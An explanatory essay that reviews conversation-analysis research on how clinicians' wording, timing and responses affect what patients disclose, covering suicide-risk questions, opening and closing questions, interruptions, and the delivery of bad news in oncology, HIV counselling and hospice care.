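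Doctors usually drop best-case wording when they already know about a problem, but these clinicians often kept it. Of 55 initial questions about thoughts, plans or future acts of self-harm, 46 were closed, and 54% of the closed questions invited a "no". That share is smaller than in the outpatient clinics, but still surprising because every patient had come in because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

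Patients disclosed self-harm, meaning thoughts or plans as well as acts, after 8% of the no-inviting questions and 65% of the yes-inviting ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the paper gives the number of no-inviting questions as both 25 and 26. It also reports disclosures after 12 of 20 yes-inviting questions, which is 60%. If 25 questions were no-inviting, the remaining 21 were yes-inviting, and the rate would be 57%. The abstract reports p < 0.05, while the results section reports p < 0.0001. The difference between the two question types is far too large to be explained by the inconsistent counts.

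The other nine questions were open, such as "How do you feel about ending your life as we speak now?" Patients gave longer answers to these and often described conflicting feelings, while 72% of answers to closed questions were minimal and followed by silence. Nine questions are too few for a reliable comparison, but an open question lets patients describe mixed feelings.

Patients' reassuring answers could also look unconvincing. The researchers called an answer disengaged if it showed at least three signs such as a flat tone, unusually quiet speech, an unchanging expression or turning away. Seven of the 20 reassuring answers to no-inviting questions were disengaged, compared with one of the nine to yes-inviting questions, a difference that chance could easily produce. A written record of an answer can miss these signs. When a clinician asked one woman whether she would be okay overnight,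 she said she would, then looked at the floor and nodded silently.

Her question also covered only one night. Eighteen of the 46 closed questions had a narrow time frame, such as "at the moment" or "today tomorrow". A patient can truthfully deny planning anything tonight and still be in danger next week.

Another six questions mentioned going home, for instance by asking whether patients could keep themselves safe if they went home. McCabe and colleagues point out that most patients want to leave after a long wait in the emergency department, and these questions make clear which answer will let them leave. Clinicians were also under pressure from a four-hour target for each patient and a shortage of hospital beds.

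Questions that asked for a prediction caused a different problem. About a third of initial questions asked what patients would do or whether they would be safe, and patients often delayed, hedged or said they couldn't know. One man, asked whether he thought he would attempt suicide again, replied "I'd like to say no" but did not think he could guarantee it. His answer need not have been evasive, since he may have had no way to know. When another clinician asked a patient whether she was scared that she might hurt herself, she could answer without making a prediction, and she said yes at once.

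NHS England's guidance *Staying safe from suicide* now discourages several of these questions, including "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" and "Can you keep yourself safe?", and suggests "What is on your mind at the moment about suicide?" It also tells practitioners not to take a denial at face value.

### What patients say when they say yes

Ford, Thomas and colleagues (2021) report the same lean towards "no" in general practice. They found that GPs "overwhelmingly" framed questions about self-harm to invite a "no", and that patients found it hard to answer yes. Their paper, *Asking about self-harm and suicide in primary care*, analyses 20 questions. According to Medical Xpress (2020), these came from 18 consultations recorded in 2014 and 2015, the only ones in a large archive that touched on either subject.

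GPs tended to ask about self-harm and suicide in one question. This avoids an awkward second question, but it makes the answer ambiguous. Someone who cuts themselves and has no wish to die would have to say yes to a question that is also about suicide, and a GP who hears "no" can't be sure the patient considered both. Ford and colleagues recommend asking about them separately.

Patients who did say yes usually went on to tell a story or add context, according to a summary of the GP study in *Morality and emotion in therapy clients’ accounts for suicidality* (2024). Many said they had not acted on the thoughts because their death would hurt other people. Ford and colleagues interpret this as an effort to avoid seeming selfish. The GPs treated these remarks as evidence of protective factors, meaning things that make suicide less likely, and showed little interest in the shame behind them. A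 remark about one's children can be evidence of both a protective factor and shame, and a GP who notes only the protective factor misses a chance to ask how bad the thoughts have become.

*Morality and emotion* examines four first appointments with psychologists in Australia, in which clients described attempting suicide, or preparing to and then stopping. When one psychologist asked about past suicidal thoughts, the client went on to describe attempts. Clients typically explained what had happened by telling how other people had wronged them. They paused where the psychologist could have responded to this mistreatment, but the psychologists mostly gave a brief acknowledgement and asked how events had affected the client. A study of four clients can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a person disclosing an attempt may want the listener to recognise that someone treated them badly,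 which a risk form has no place for.

### Getting to the question

Many clinicians don't ask about suicide at all. *This is a question we have to ask everyone* (O'Reilly, Kiyimba and Karim, 2016) examined 28 mental health assessments of children and young people. Practitioners asked about self-harm and suicide in 13 of them. *A discourse analysis of suicide ideation assessment* (Paulus, Al-Khateeb and colleagues) examined 121 exam interviews in which first-year health students spoke to actors showing symptoms of depression. Only 66 (55%) included a suicide assessment. The psychiatrists in the outpatient study asked in about a quarter of visits. Some patients may not have needed the question that day.

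Clinicians who do ask about suicide often lead up to the question. One way is to say first that suicidal thoughts are common, as in NHS England's example: "Many people have thoughts about ending their lives. Is this something you've experienced?" This normalising preface makes a "yes" less shameful by telling the patient that many others have had such thoughts. The wording of the question also affects the answer, and this one invites a "yes".

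A clinician can undo the benefit of a normalising preface by following it with a question that favours a "no". One of the outpatient psychiatrists began with a normalising remark about stressful times but then asked, "Any thoughts of harming yourself?" The patient immediately said no. The psychiatrist added, "Or anybody else for that matter", and after 0.8 seconds the patient quietly said no again. The patient may well have had no such thoughts.

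Other clinicians present the question as routine. The practitioners whom O'Reilly and colleagues recorded sometimes told young people that outside agencies required it. A teenager who hears that everyone gets the question need not wonder what they did to prompt it. But this also makes the question sound like paperwork, and a quick "no" is the easiest way to get through it. Mrs Day's psychiatrist similarly said "I need to ask you", which McCabe and colleagues see as playing down the psychiatrist's own part in asking.

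Practitioners in the same study also used a more gradual approach, asking first about feelings and behaviour and then about self-harm and suicide. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that question design affected how open young people were to engaging with the practitioner. The gradual approach seems more promising because talking about suicide is a smaller step for a young person who has already talked about feeling hopeless. But it takes longer, and the practitioner has to remember to go on to ask about self-harm and suicide.

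Expressing concern gives patients another reason to answer, because it shows that the person asking wants to know. In the exam that Paulus and colleagues studied, some students expressed concern, while others said that suicidal thoughts were common or normal. The researchers recommend doing both while exploring the patient's depressive symptoms. The exam could not test that advice, because the patients were played by actors who had no suicidal thoughts of their own to hide.

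Concern comes more naturally on helplines because the caller has chosen to make contact. *Morality and emotion* describes a 2021 study by Iversen in which call-takers on a suicide helpline treated suicidal thoughts as a feeling, which let them sympathise with the feeling without endorsing suicide. A GP could use this technique too, though a patient who came in about a bad knee may be less ready for it than a helpline caller.

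None of these studies measured whether one preface leads patients to disclose more than another does. The case for normalising or showing concern is that each addresses a fear patients report, such as shame or stigma. Calling the question routine addresses the narrower fear of being singled out, so it is a reasonable addition but a weak choice on its own.

### Does the wording cause the answer?

None of these researchers assigned the wording of the questions, so a psychiatrist who was already worried about a patient may have asked "Are you feeling suicidal?", and the patient may have answered "yes" however the question was worded.

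In the outpatient study, McCabe and colleagues checked for this using separate ratings of the patients' symptoms. Psychiatrists were not significantly more likely to ask patients with higher ratings yes-inviting questions (p = 0.23). In the emergency department paper, McCabe and colleagues cite this result in reply to the same worry but credit it to the GP study.

This reply is fairly weak. Only about 16 of the 66 psychiatric patients with ratings were in the higher group, so the test could easily have missed a real tendency. For patients with schizophrenia, who made up most of the sample, the rating was a general depression score that included suicidal thoughts, so it might not have reflected what the psychiatrist noticed during the visit.

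The outpatient paper also cites contrary evidence from a study in which psychiatrists' written predictions identified 22.7% of later suicide attempts, while their frowning and longer gazes at the patient predicted around 90%. McCabe and colleagues infer that doctors perceive risk without being aware of it, and they acknowledge that the choice of question may reflect an intuitive assessment. A symptom score would not rule this out.

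This problem would be smaller if each psychiatrist used the same wording out of habit, because the wording would then not depend on the patient. Of the 35 psychiatrists, 24 asked only no-inviting questions and seven asked only yes-inviting ones. This is weak evidence of habit, because they asked fewer than three questions each on average, and any who asked only one could not have varied the wording.

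Answers also cluster by clinician. The 55 questions in the emergency department came from 23 clinicians talking to 45 patients, but Fisher's test treats each answer as independent. If a few warm, unhurried clinicians preferred yes-inviting questions, their patients might have disclosed more because of the warmth, and the test would not separate that effect from the effect of the wording. The very small p-values therefore make the result look more certain than it is.

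The questions also differed in content. "Do you have any plans to do anything to harm yourself?" invites a "no", but it also asks about something rarer than suicidal thoughts. A patient who thinks about dying every day but has no plan can truthfully say no. Of the questions about the future, 63% invited a "no", compared with 54% of closed questions overall. Some of the gap between 8% and 65% could therefore come from what the clinicians asked about.

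The hardest problem is that nobody knows which answers were true. In the emergency department, patients' reasons for attending made suicidal thoughts likely, but someone who took an overdose the night before may no longer want to die. Patients also had to agree to be recorded, and those who refused may have had more they wanted to conceal. Fewer than half of the patients approached for the outpatient study agreed, compared with 48 of the 82 approached in the emergency department.

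Even so, wording probably has some effect. Both of McCabe's studies found a pattern in the same direction, and wording changed how often patients said yes in the American trial that randomly assigned "something" or "anything". The true effect in suicide assessments is probably smaller than the gap between 8% and 65%, because that gap also reflects clinicians' suspicions and the content of their questions. Clinicians still have good reason to avoid questions that invite a "no", because a false "no" usually ends the enquiry.

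A study in Obegi's review gives better evidence that the same person will answer differently. Nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied having them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. The thoughts may have passed for some of them, but probably not for most, and Obegi blames the way clinicians ask ("the problem is us"). But the phone call changed more than the wording of the question, because it also meant telling another person.

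## What do the timing of a question and the reaction to an answer change?

A question with the same wording can get a different answer at the start of a visit than at the end. How the doctor reacts to an answer also affects how much the patient adds to it.

### The opening question

Doctors usually begin the medical part of a visit by asking why the patient has come. Heritage and Robinson (2006), in *The structure of patients' presenting concerns*, compared these questions in 302 recorded visits to 77 doctors. About 62% were general questions such as "What can I do for you today?" Another 27% asked the patient to confirm something the doctor already knew, as in "I understand you're having some sinus problems today?" Patients gave longer answers to the general questions and named more separate symptoms in response.

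*Soliciting patients' presenting concerns* (Robinson, 2006) describes a woman whose doctor asked what he could do for her. She said she had pain in her shoulder and upper arm, had needed surgery for a frozen shoulder on the other side, and wanted to keep this one from getting stuck. If he had asked her to confirm that she had a sore shoulder, she could have just said "yes", without mentioning the surgery or what she hoped to prevent.

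Doctors often ask for confirmation while reading a note that a nurse made before the visit. This may explain part of the difference, because people don't usually tell others what they think those others already know. A patient who has just described the problem to a nurse may see no need to repeat it all. Doctors in urban clinics were also more likely to ask for confirmation, which suggests that the choice of question depends on the clinic's routine as well as on how much a particular patient has to say.

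A general question can also be wrong for the type of visit. Robinson studied 182 American and British visits, including 15 follow-ups on a problem the doctor had already treated. In four of the follow-ups, the doctor opened as if the problem were new, and this caused trouble each time. One doctor asked "So what can I do for you today", and the patient got no further than "Uhm". The doctor then said "Oh yes" and asked about her dizziness, but by then the patient could tell that the doctor had forgotten why she was there.

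Similar opening questions can be about different things. "How are you?" is about a patient's general state, while "How are you feeling?" is usually about a condition that both people know of. A patient with a severe sinus infection answered "Okay" to "How are you?" and, moments later, "Better" to "How are you feeling today?" Another doctor opened a routine check with "anything new?", a wording that favours the answer "no". The patient waited 0.8 seconds and said there was nothing "really too new", but then described a pain in her head she had never had before. The doctor spent a long time on it and could not diagnose it.

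In a study of 142 patients and 28 doctors, Robinson and Heritage (*Physicians' opening questions and patients' satisfaction*, 2006) found that patients rated a doctor's listening more highly when the doctor began with an open question.

### How soon doctors interrupt

A good opening question achieves little if the doctor cuts off the answer. The best-known figure comes from a 1984 study by Howard Beckman and Richard Frankel, in which doctors interrupted patients after 18 seconds on average. Interruptions occurred in 69% of visits, and only one of 52 interrupted patients went on to finish listing their concerns. But the study covered just 74 visits to an inner-city practice, and most of the doctors were still in training.

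Marvel, Epstein, Beckman and colleagues repeated the study with 29 experienced family doctors and 264 visits in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* (1999). The doctors asked for the patient's concerns in 75% of visits, but patients finished their answer in only 28% of all visits. Doctors who cut the answer short did so after 23 seconds on average, usually when the patient had mentioned one concern.

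Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues reviewed 112 visits for *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, drawn from trials of tools that help patients and doctors choose a treatment together. Clinicians asked for the patient's concerns in only 40 visits (36%). They interrupted 27 of those 40 patients, after a median of 11 seconds. Clinicians may have asked so rarely partly because 51 of the visits were to specialists, who often know why a patient has come.

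Singh Ospina and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that clinicians now interrupt sooner than in earlier studies. Their 11 seconds is a median, while the earlier 18 and 23 seconds are means, which a few long answers can raise considerably. One of the 27 patients spoke for 234 seconds before being interrupted. The quartiles and range in the paper imply a mean of at least about 19 seconds, which is no shorter than the 18 seconds reported in 1984.

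The word "interrupt" is also misleading, because in all three studies a doctor could interrupt without talking over the patient. A closed question counted as an interruption if the patient had not finished listing concerns. So did "Tell me more about your pain", because it steers the patient towards one concern. Marvel and colleagues therefore prefer the word "redirection". They admit that their coding was unfair to doctors who explored one problem and then asked "Anything else?" In *Speaking and interruptions during primary care office visits* (2001), a study of 60 visits with doctors in training, the doctors interrupted patients before they had finished speaking only a quarter of the time.

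In the study by Marvel and colleagues, patients who raised at least one concern and finished their answer took 32 seconds on average, about six seconds more than patients got overall. Marvel and colleagues argue that letting patients finish therefore takes very little time. But patients with short stories are more likely to finish before the doctor says anything, so the finished answers are mostly short ones and can't be used to tell how long the interrupted patients would have gone on.

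The same problem affects a dispute about the newer study, in which uninterrupted patients finished in a median of six seconds. Mohammed and Yeung (2019) object in *Physicians Interrupting Patients* that at least half of the patients should then have finished before an interruption at 11 seconds. But the six seconds comes from the 13 patients who finished, many of whom may have said only that they had no concerns, and the 11 seconds comes from the 27 who were interrupted. Singh Ospina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients who could talk freely took 92 seconds on average. That is a better estimate of the time patients need, and it is about a tenth of a 15-minute visit.

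It is less clear how much interrupting patients reduces what they disclose. In the 1999 study, patients who finished their answer raised 1.30 concerns on average and the others raised 1.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third of the redirected patients later mentioned another concern. Failing to ask about concerns made a clearer difference. Patients raised a new concern after the doctor had finished taking the history in 35% of visits where the doctor hadn't asked about concerns and 15% of visits where the doctor had. But counting concerns doesn't measure how much a patient would have said about each.

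### What the doctor does with the answer

After the patient has explained the problem, the doctor starts to take a history. *Opening Up History-Taking*, a conference paper from August 2026, examines the doctor's first history-taking question in 198 consultations. In one of the four main types, the doctor asks when the symptoms began and how long they have lasted. According to the paper, these questions show what doctors expect a patient's account to contain. A doctor who asks for a missing date may be thorough, but may also pass over what the patient has just emphasised.

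From here on, patients often have to fit anything extra into their answers. *Breaking the sequential mold* (Stivers and Heritage, 2001) examines one ordinary visit in which a patient repeatedly said more than the questions called for. The doctor and patient both treated the history as a series of questions needing limited answers, so the patient had to make each addition seem justified. Doctors may not respond as a friend would to the stories patients add, but Stivers and Heritage point out that doctors can still learn from them.

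Additions are easy to miss because patients often use them to explain something else. In another recorded visit, a man kept mentioning his mother's stroke, once to say when his drinking began and once to explain why he didn't exercise. He never presented the stroke as a problem in its own right, so the physician assistant could keep discussing his drinking and exercise without responding to it.

Some doctors blame the word "okay" for closing off answers like these. John Verby, who founded a training programme for medical students in Minnesota, wanted students to stop using it because patients might take it as approval of harmful habits. In his example, a student asks Mr Jones how much alcohol he drinks in a week, hears "about a six-pack of beer", and says "Ok. What about tobacco?" Beach, in *Preserving and Constraining Options*, notes that this seems to be a reconstruction, not a recording.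 He argues that "okay" here accepts the answer as sufficient and prepares for the next topic, but doesn't express approval.

Beach's explanation is more convincing, and it suggests that banning "okay" would not help much, because "What about tobacco?" would end the discussion of alcohol even without an "okay" before it. If the student had said "Okay, and has it always been about that much?", Mr Jones could have said more about his drinking.

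Silence can also give a patient time to say more. In one of Robinson's transcripts, a doctor reading a patient's notes says "Your ear's poppin', huh". The patient agrees and suggests that there may be fluid or wax. The doctor says nothing. After 0.2 seconds the patient adds that it isn't as bad today, and after another 1.5 seconds that it started about two weeks ago. The doctor had asked only for confirmation, and may have stayed quiet just to read.

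Doctors can encourage patients more actively by repeating what the patients have said. *Providing Opportunities for Patients to Say More about Their Pain* (Jenkins, Parry and Pino, 2021) examines 23 episodes in which experienced doctors did this, drawn from 37 hospice consultations. The doctors matched the rhythm of the patient's answer and let their voices fall at the end. This gave patients an opportunity to say more about their pain without the doctors asking another question.

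The interruption studies could count the same behaviour as a fault. One of Marvel and colleagues' examples of a redirection is a doctor who strokes his beard and says "chest pain". Both views can be right because they concern different kinds of disclosure. Repeating "chest pain" encourages a patient to say more about the pain but may keep them from raising a second problem. A doctor who wants a full list of concerns should wait before repeating a patient's words, but one who has just heard a hint of something serious should probably follow it up at once.

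Even asking for a number can lead to a fuller account. Jenkins, Parry and Faull (2021), in *A direct observation of pain scale use*, found five episodes in which palliative care doctors used a scale to ask how bad a patient's pain was. Patients generally described several aspects of the pain, and the doctors encouraged them to do so. But two of the five involved a misunderstanding about the scale, which the doctors had to resolve without seeming to blame the patient.

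### Open questions and what follows them

Medical educators have long advised doctors to ask open questions. Debra Roter, a researcher on medical communication, says in *Talk to your patients so they'll talk to you* that one well-placed open question yields more than a series of closed ones. In the 1980s, she and a colleague recorded 43 primary care practitioners interviewing people trained to simulate patients with two standard cases. Overall, the practitioners obtained only slightly more than half of the information that experts considered important, and the range was 9% to 85%.

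Open questions correlated at 0.72 with how much the simulators disclosed, compared with 0.37 for closed questions. The abstract lists these two figures in the opposite order but also says that open questions had the much stronger link. Clinical expertise correlated at only 0.16 with disclosure. Practitioners who told the simulators more about the likely course of the illness also heard more from them (a correlation of 0.44).

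This is weaker support for open questions than it seems, because the simulators were working from prepared cases. If they were trained to volunteer more in reply to an open question, the correlation partly reflects that training. Longer interviews also allow more questions and more disclosure.

In *Identifying Medical Interview Behaviors that Best Elicit Information from Patients*, Takemura, Atsumi and Tsuda (2007) studied 315 outpatient interviews with real patients. Doctors obtained more information when they encouraged patients to continue, moved gradually from open to closed questions, and summarised what they had heard. These links remained after adjusting for interview length and the doctor's other behaviour. Asking open questions was not in itself linked to obtaining more information.

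One rater scored both the doctor's behaviour and the amount of information from the recordings, so a good impression of the doctor could have raised both scores. Even so, the result fits the recordings of individual visits better than a simple rule about open questions does, because encouraging, narrowing down and summarising all depend on what the patient has just said.

Disclosure therefore depends on at least three turns: the question, the answer and the reaction to the answer. A good question may bring out the first hint of a problem, but a poor reaction can still keep the patient from saying more, as when a psychiatrist presses for a yes or no after a patient has answered a question about suicide with a story. A good reaction can make up for a narrow question, as the silence did for the patient with the popping ear. To find out whether a reaction worked, a researcher also needs the fourth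 turn, which shows how the patient responded.

### Asking for more at the end

Many doctors wait until the end of a visit to ask "Anything else you want to discuss?" Patients commonly understand this question as a way of closing the visit, according to research cited in *The elicitation and management of multiple health concerns in GP consultations* (Stuart, Leydon and colleagues, 2018). Early in the visit, a "yes" only adds an item to the list of things to discuss. By the end, the doctor has usually recommended a treatment, and a patient who says "yes" has to restart a visit that both people were about to finish. The patient may also worry about taking up too much time.

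Stuart and colleagues coded 185 recordings from the British trial of "some" and "any". GPs in the usual-care group asked about additional concerns during the opening in only 5 of 78 visits. GPs trained to ask early did so far more often, which led patients to volunteer concerns earlier. Patients volunteered 72 additional concerns during the opening, 61 of them in visits with trained GPs. They volunteered another 90 while the GP was recommending treatment, 65 of them in visits with GPs who hadn't received the training.

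Each group supplied about half of the visits, so the number of visits alone doesn't explain the difference in timing. But patients volunteered a similar total across those two phases, with 86 additional concerns in visits with trained GPs and 76 in the others. The training mainly led patients to raise their concerns earlier.

GPs dealt with 95% of the concerns that patients voiced, whether early or late in the visit, including all 11 psychological ones. Asking early probably helped GPs plan their time, but the recordings offer little evidence that it brought out concerns patients would otherwise have kept to themselves. The recordings may also be missing the patients for whom this matters most, since Stuart and colleagues suggest that people with psychological concerns may have been less willing to take part.

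Comparing early and late questions properly would require a trial in which doctors ask the same question either early or late in the visit. The British recordings don't allow that comparison because GPs without the training rarely asked a general question about further concerns at any stage. The evidence against asking "Anything else?" late comes mostly from patients' responses in individual recordings.

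Asking early also has a drawback. Robinson and Heritage argue that patients tend to take "other issues" to mean new problems, so an early question steers them away from problems that already have a diagnosis, and therefore from much of the care for long-term conditions. A patient with depression in their notes might not think of its return as one of the "other issues", so the doctor would do better to ask about the depression by name.

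At the end of a visit, patients may still need a chance to ask about what the doctor has told them. *What Questions Do You Have?* (2022) describes a course that taught medical students to ask that question instead of "Do you have any questions?" The students kept using it, but it is unclear whether patients ask more as a result. The new wording is also a poor substitute for asking about further concerns, because patients tend to think "questions" refers to what they have already discussed.

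Marvel and colleagues point out that patients may put off emotional topics until they know whether they can trust the doctor, or until the doctor raises the subject. Pino, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk*, found that experienced palliative care doctors first invited patients to say more without assuming that they were worried about dying. If a patient continued without mentioning such worries, the doctors sometimes suggested that the patient might have them, but only later in the consultation. A patient who leaves suicidal thoughts off a list of concerns in the first minute might be ready to talk about them by the tenth, so a list requested early may be incomplete.

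## How does the delivery of bad news affect what patients say?

When a doctor gives bad news, the doctor discloses first, but what the patient says next can matter just as much. The patient may have misunderstood the news, be afraid of something the doctor could help with, or intend to stop treatment. Whether the patient tells the doctor any of this depends partly on how the doctor gave the news.

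In a 1961 survey, 90% of American doctors said they would not tell a patient about a finding of cancer, according to the sociologist Douglas Maynard's *How to tell patients bad news* (1997). By 1979, 97% said in a similar survey that they would. That left the question of how to tell patients, which Maynard has studied in medicine and in everyday life.

### Forecasting, bluntness and stalling

Some doctors state bad news bluntly as soon as they walk in. This is honest, but it gives the patient no time to prepare, and the patient often gets angry at the doctor. In *On "realization" in everyday life* (1996), Maynard describes people who deny blunt news, blame someone for it or take it as a joke. A patient who is angry at the doctor is unlikely to mention a fear about the illness.

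Other doctors start to tell the truth, see that the patient is upset, and retreat into euphemisms or false reassurance. Some patients then wrongly think the news is good, while others end up more frightened than the plain facts would have made them. Their next questions may be based on a mistaken idea of what illness they have or whether they will recover.

Maynard recommends forecasting, which means warning the patient that bad news is coming. The doctor might say "I am sorry, but I have some bad news" and wait until the patient seems ready. A serious expression or a closed office door can also serve as a warning. This gives the patient a turn to speak before the news, and the patient often uses it to guess, "It is cancer, isn't it?" The doctor then only has to confirm it. Maynard argues that people take in bad news better this way because they work it out for themselves first.

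A guess can also be a disclosure. If a patient with a lung disease guesses that it is cancer, the doctor learns of a fear the patient might never have mentioned and can deal with it straight away.

Maynard's data for this argument included more than 100 narratives in which people described giving or receiving bad news. These narratives are good evidence of how people make sense of a delivery, but weaker evidence that forecasting improves understanding. Someone who is still angry may remember an ordinary delivery as blunt. Also, the news that is hardest to forecast, such as a sudden death, is among the hardest to take in.

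How much warning people need also depends on what they already expect. Maynard points out that a family that has lived with a terminal illness for months needs much less warning than one facing a sudden accident. In *Patients’ preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia* (2023), one patient described the shock of an abrupt diagnosis: "I never thought it was cancer. I thought it was a tumor." This patient had taken a tumour to be something minor, which a doctor could have discovered by asking.

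### Asking what the patient thinks

Maynard (1991), in *The perspective-display series and the delivery and receipt of diagnostic news*, examined a way of giving news in which the clinician first asks what the patient or parent thinks is wrong. After they answer, the clinician presents the diagnosis as agreeing with that answer or adding to it.

In one case, a clinician at a clinic that assessed children's development asked a mother what she saw as her son's difficulty. She said that he didn't understand everything and that his speech was often hard to follow. The clinician asked whether she had any idea why, and she said no. The clinician then told her that the team basically agreed, because they thought his main problem did involve language.

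The clinician began the diagnosis with the mother's own description of what she had noticed at home, which she could hardly reject without contradicting herself. Her "no" was also useful, because the clinician learned from it that any explanation of the cause would be new to her.

*The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes* reports that clinicians also ask terminally ill patients how they see their current health and help them put the bad news into words before giving a clinical view.

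The series is partly a method of persuasion, which makes it a less reliable way to find out what people think. Ekberg, Parry and colleagues (2021) reviewed 26 studies of recorded conversations in *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life*, and note that clinicians build the patient's view into what they say next even when the clinicians' own view differs. A parent who hears "we basically agree with you" may find it awkward to say that the clinician has missed the point. The clinician should therefore leave room for an objection after the diagnosis.

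A patient who knows that the doctor has the scan results may also hear "What do you think is wrong?" as a test, like a question from a teacher who already knows the answer. The question delays the news too, so it looks like stalling.

The doctor can avoid much of this by asking about something the patient knows. "What have the other doctors told you so far?" is a real question, and the answer shows where to begin. The mother heard the first part of the diagnosis after two questions, so asking need not take long. In *Discussing prognosis and the end of life* (2022), patients with advanced cancer or chronic lung disease also advised doctors to find out how much a patient wants to know about the prognosis. They wanted a clear message and a check that the patient had understood it.

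This is a good answer for most conversations about prognosis, but it works less well for someone who has waited a week for a biopsy result or has just asked outright whether it is cancer. Asking that patient for their own view delays the result, and a short warning followed by the result would be better.

### "What if" questions in HIV counselling

Some bad news concerns things that may never happen. *Invoking a hostile world* (Peräkylä, 1993) studied HIV counselling at a London hospital when the virus usually led to a fatal illness. Most of the patients had haemophilia and had caught HIV from a contaminated blood product. Many were still fairly well, but their counsellors wanted them to talk about becoming ill and dying so that they could prepare. The 27 recorded sessions involved seven counsellors and 20 patients, and contained 76 stretches of talk about the future.

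Counsellors sometimes asked patients about their greatest concerns or followed up on a worry a patient had mentioned. They also asked hypothetical questions, describing a possible future and asking what the patient would fear or how they would cope.

One patient could not decide whether to have a knee operation. He and his brother Christian both had HIV, and he said that Christian seemed to be getting much worse. The counsellor asked how the patient's life would change if Christian died in the next few months, adding, "I'm not saying he's going to but if he did." He didn't think it would change much, because they had drifted apart. She then asked whether it would make his life easier. He said it might, but he was really thinking about doing or saying something he would feel guilty about if Christian died.

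He had not mentioned guilt when explaining his doubts about the operation or answering the first hypothetical question, so the counsellor's follow-up probably mattered as much as the hypothetical wording.

Before asking these questions, counsellors always waited for the patient to hint at the subject or used earlier questions to give the patient a chance to do so. In this case, the hint was the remark that Christian was getting worse. The question then seemed to continue the patient's own line of thought, which made it harder to refuse to answer.

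They also stressed that the situation was imaginary, either by saying things like "this is all hypothetical" or by being more tentative than they needed to be, as in "if it was to be positive" about a test result. Sometimes they made the subject general. One counsellor wanted to know what would be hardest for a woman if a man called Mr Brown died, and remarked that "any of us can die in crashes or anything".

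According to Peräkylä, this made the questions answerable because neither person had to claim the event would happen. A patient could not easily refuse by saying "I don't think he'll die", since the counsellor had not said he would. Almost any answer also kept the conversation within the imagined future, since even "nothing would change" describes life after Christian's death. With a direct question such as "Are you afraid your brother is dying?", the counsellor would have been asking the patient to admit to a fear and to treat the death as likely.

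Hypothetical questions also helped the counsellors by letting them discuss the future without predicting it. The course of HIV varied a great deal, and some counsellors were social workers or psychologists with no authority to give a prognosis.

But the wording could also suggest bad news. Peräkylä points out that people who ask which book you would take to a desert island don't stress that the trip is hypothetical. When a counsellor says of a man's death, "I'm not saying he's going to," the disclaimer suggests that he might die. A patient who had never considered the possibility could leave more worried, though the counsellors reduced this risk by waiting for a hint.

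Preparation did not always work. One counsellor asked Mrs Wood how she would live if her husband's HIV test came back positive. She said tearfully that she didn't know. The counsellor invited her to guess, and later tried again by linking the question to something her husband had said. Mrs Wood finally explained that she was not much use for hypothetical things, because what was actually happening was as much as she could cope with. Her refusal was also an important disclosure, arguably more useful than the answer the counsellor wanted.

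The study cannot show how much the preparation helped, because the counsellors never asked a question without that preparation. Parry, Land and Seymour (2014), in *How to communicate with patients about future illness progression*, reviewed 19 publications on talk about difficult futures and concluded that patients usually engage with hypothetical questions. Twelve of the 19 described such questions, but five of those drew on HIV counselling, so the 12 are not independent tests. Parry and colleagues also suggested that decisions about an imaginary future may not seem real to the people making them, but nobody had examined this.

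A newer Norwegian study shows the same technique with a different illness. Winsnes, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Future Changes in Communication Using Hypothetical Scenarios*, recorded four couples in which one partner had primary progressive aphasia, a form of dementia that first affects language. A speech and language therapist used hypothetical scenarios to raise future changes, including losing the capacity to make decisions. The couples could discuss these changes without having to apply them to themselves.

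That made the subject easier to approach, but a couple could also discuss it without revealing their own fears. The therapist was the study's lead author, although colleagues did the first transcription and analysis. Winsnes and colleagues studied four couples without a comparison, so they can show how the technique worked in these sessions, but not whether a plain question would have worked as well.

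### Talking about death without naming it

Doctors and patients often discuss dying without using the word. Karen Lutfey and Douglas Maynard's *Bad news in oncology* (1998) examines an oncologist who did this. He told one patient there was a possibility that "things might not go so well for you". Parry and colleagues found no other study of how patients respond when a doctor alludes to dying this way.

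Some patients moved away from the subject. Others said little and appeared stoic, or showed that they understood what the oncologist meant. With these other patients, he gradually became more explicit, until he and the patient were both speaking more directly. An allusion lets patients avoid the subject without refusing to discuss it, so doctors can use it to find out whether a patient is ready to discuss it.

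The stoic response is the hardest to interpret, because a patient who says almost nothing may have accepted the news, be in shock, or not have understood it. The oncologist gave such patients more chances to show which it was by continuing a little at a time.

Indirect wording can also leave patients unsure what they have heard. In the visits examined in *Philosophy leading the way* (2024), doctors mentioned cancer and tumours when discussing patients' conditions and treatment, but none said "This is your diagnosis". *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations* (2026) describes oncologists who softened bad news with phrases like "tiny gland", or changed the subject after giving it. Some patients asked questions later in the visit that suggested they had only just taken the news in. Such questions let the doctor correct misunderstandings, but a patient who understands the news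 only after leaving can no longer ask about it during the visit.

A soft phrase can also frighten people. One doctor quoted in *Physicians’ Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* (2023) saw a patient's face change at the words "for now". The doctor had not mentioned death, but believed the patient had taken the words as a reference to it and that this led to "some kind of panic attack" after the door closed. If the doctor had asked what "for now" meant to her, she might have voiced her fear while someone was there to respond.

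Doctors also miss the chance to hear patients' fears when they hurry on to something hopeful. Parry and colleagues describe a study in which oncologists followed bad or uncertain news immediately with better news. Patients responded to the better news, because people generally respond to the last thing said. If a doctor says that the cancer has grown but that there is another drug to try, the patient will probably ask about the drug. An assistant that put both in one message might well get the same response. Ekberg and colleagues therefore advise clinicians to save positive points until it is time to close that part of the conversation.

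### How hospice doctors invite patients to raise dying

Pino and colleagues give the most detailed account of how doctors can bring up dying without imposing the subject. They analysed 37 consultations at an English hospice. Fourteen of these, involving three experienced doctors, included talk about the end of life. The doctors most often invited patients or their companions to expand on something they had already said, which happened 48 times. They also asked 33 general exploratory questions, gave 16 hints and made nine proposals to discuss the subject.

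In one visit, a man with cancer came with his brother, who said the patient panicked when he was in pain. The doctor asked what went through the patient's mind at those times. The patient said, "It's just cough". The doctor asked what he thought was going to happen, and the patient said he thought "this is it now". The patient raised the possibility of dying, though the doctor had not used the word.

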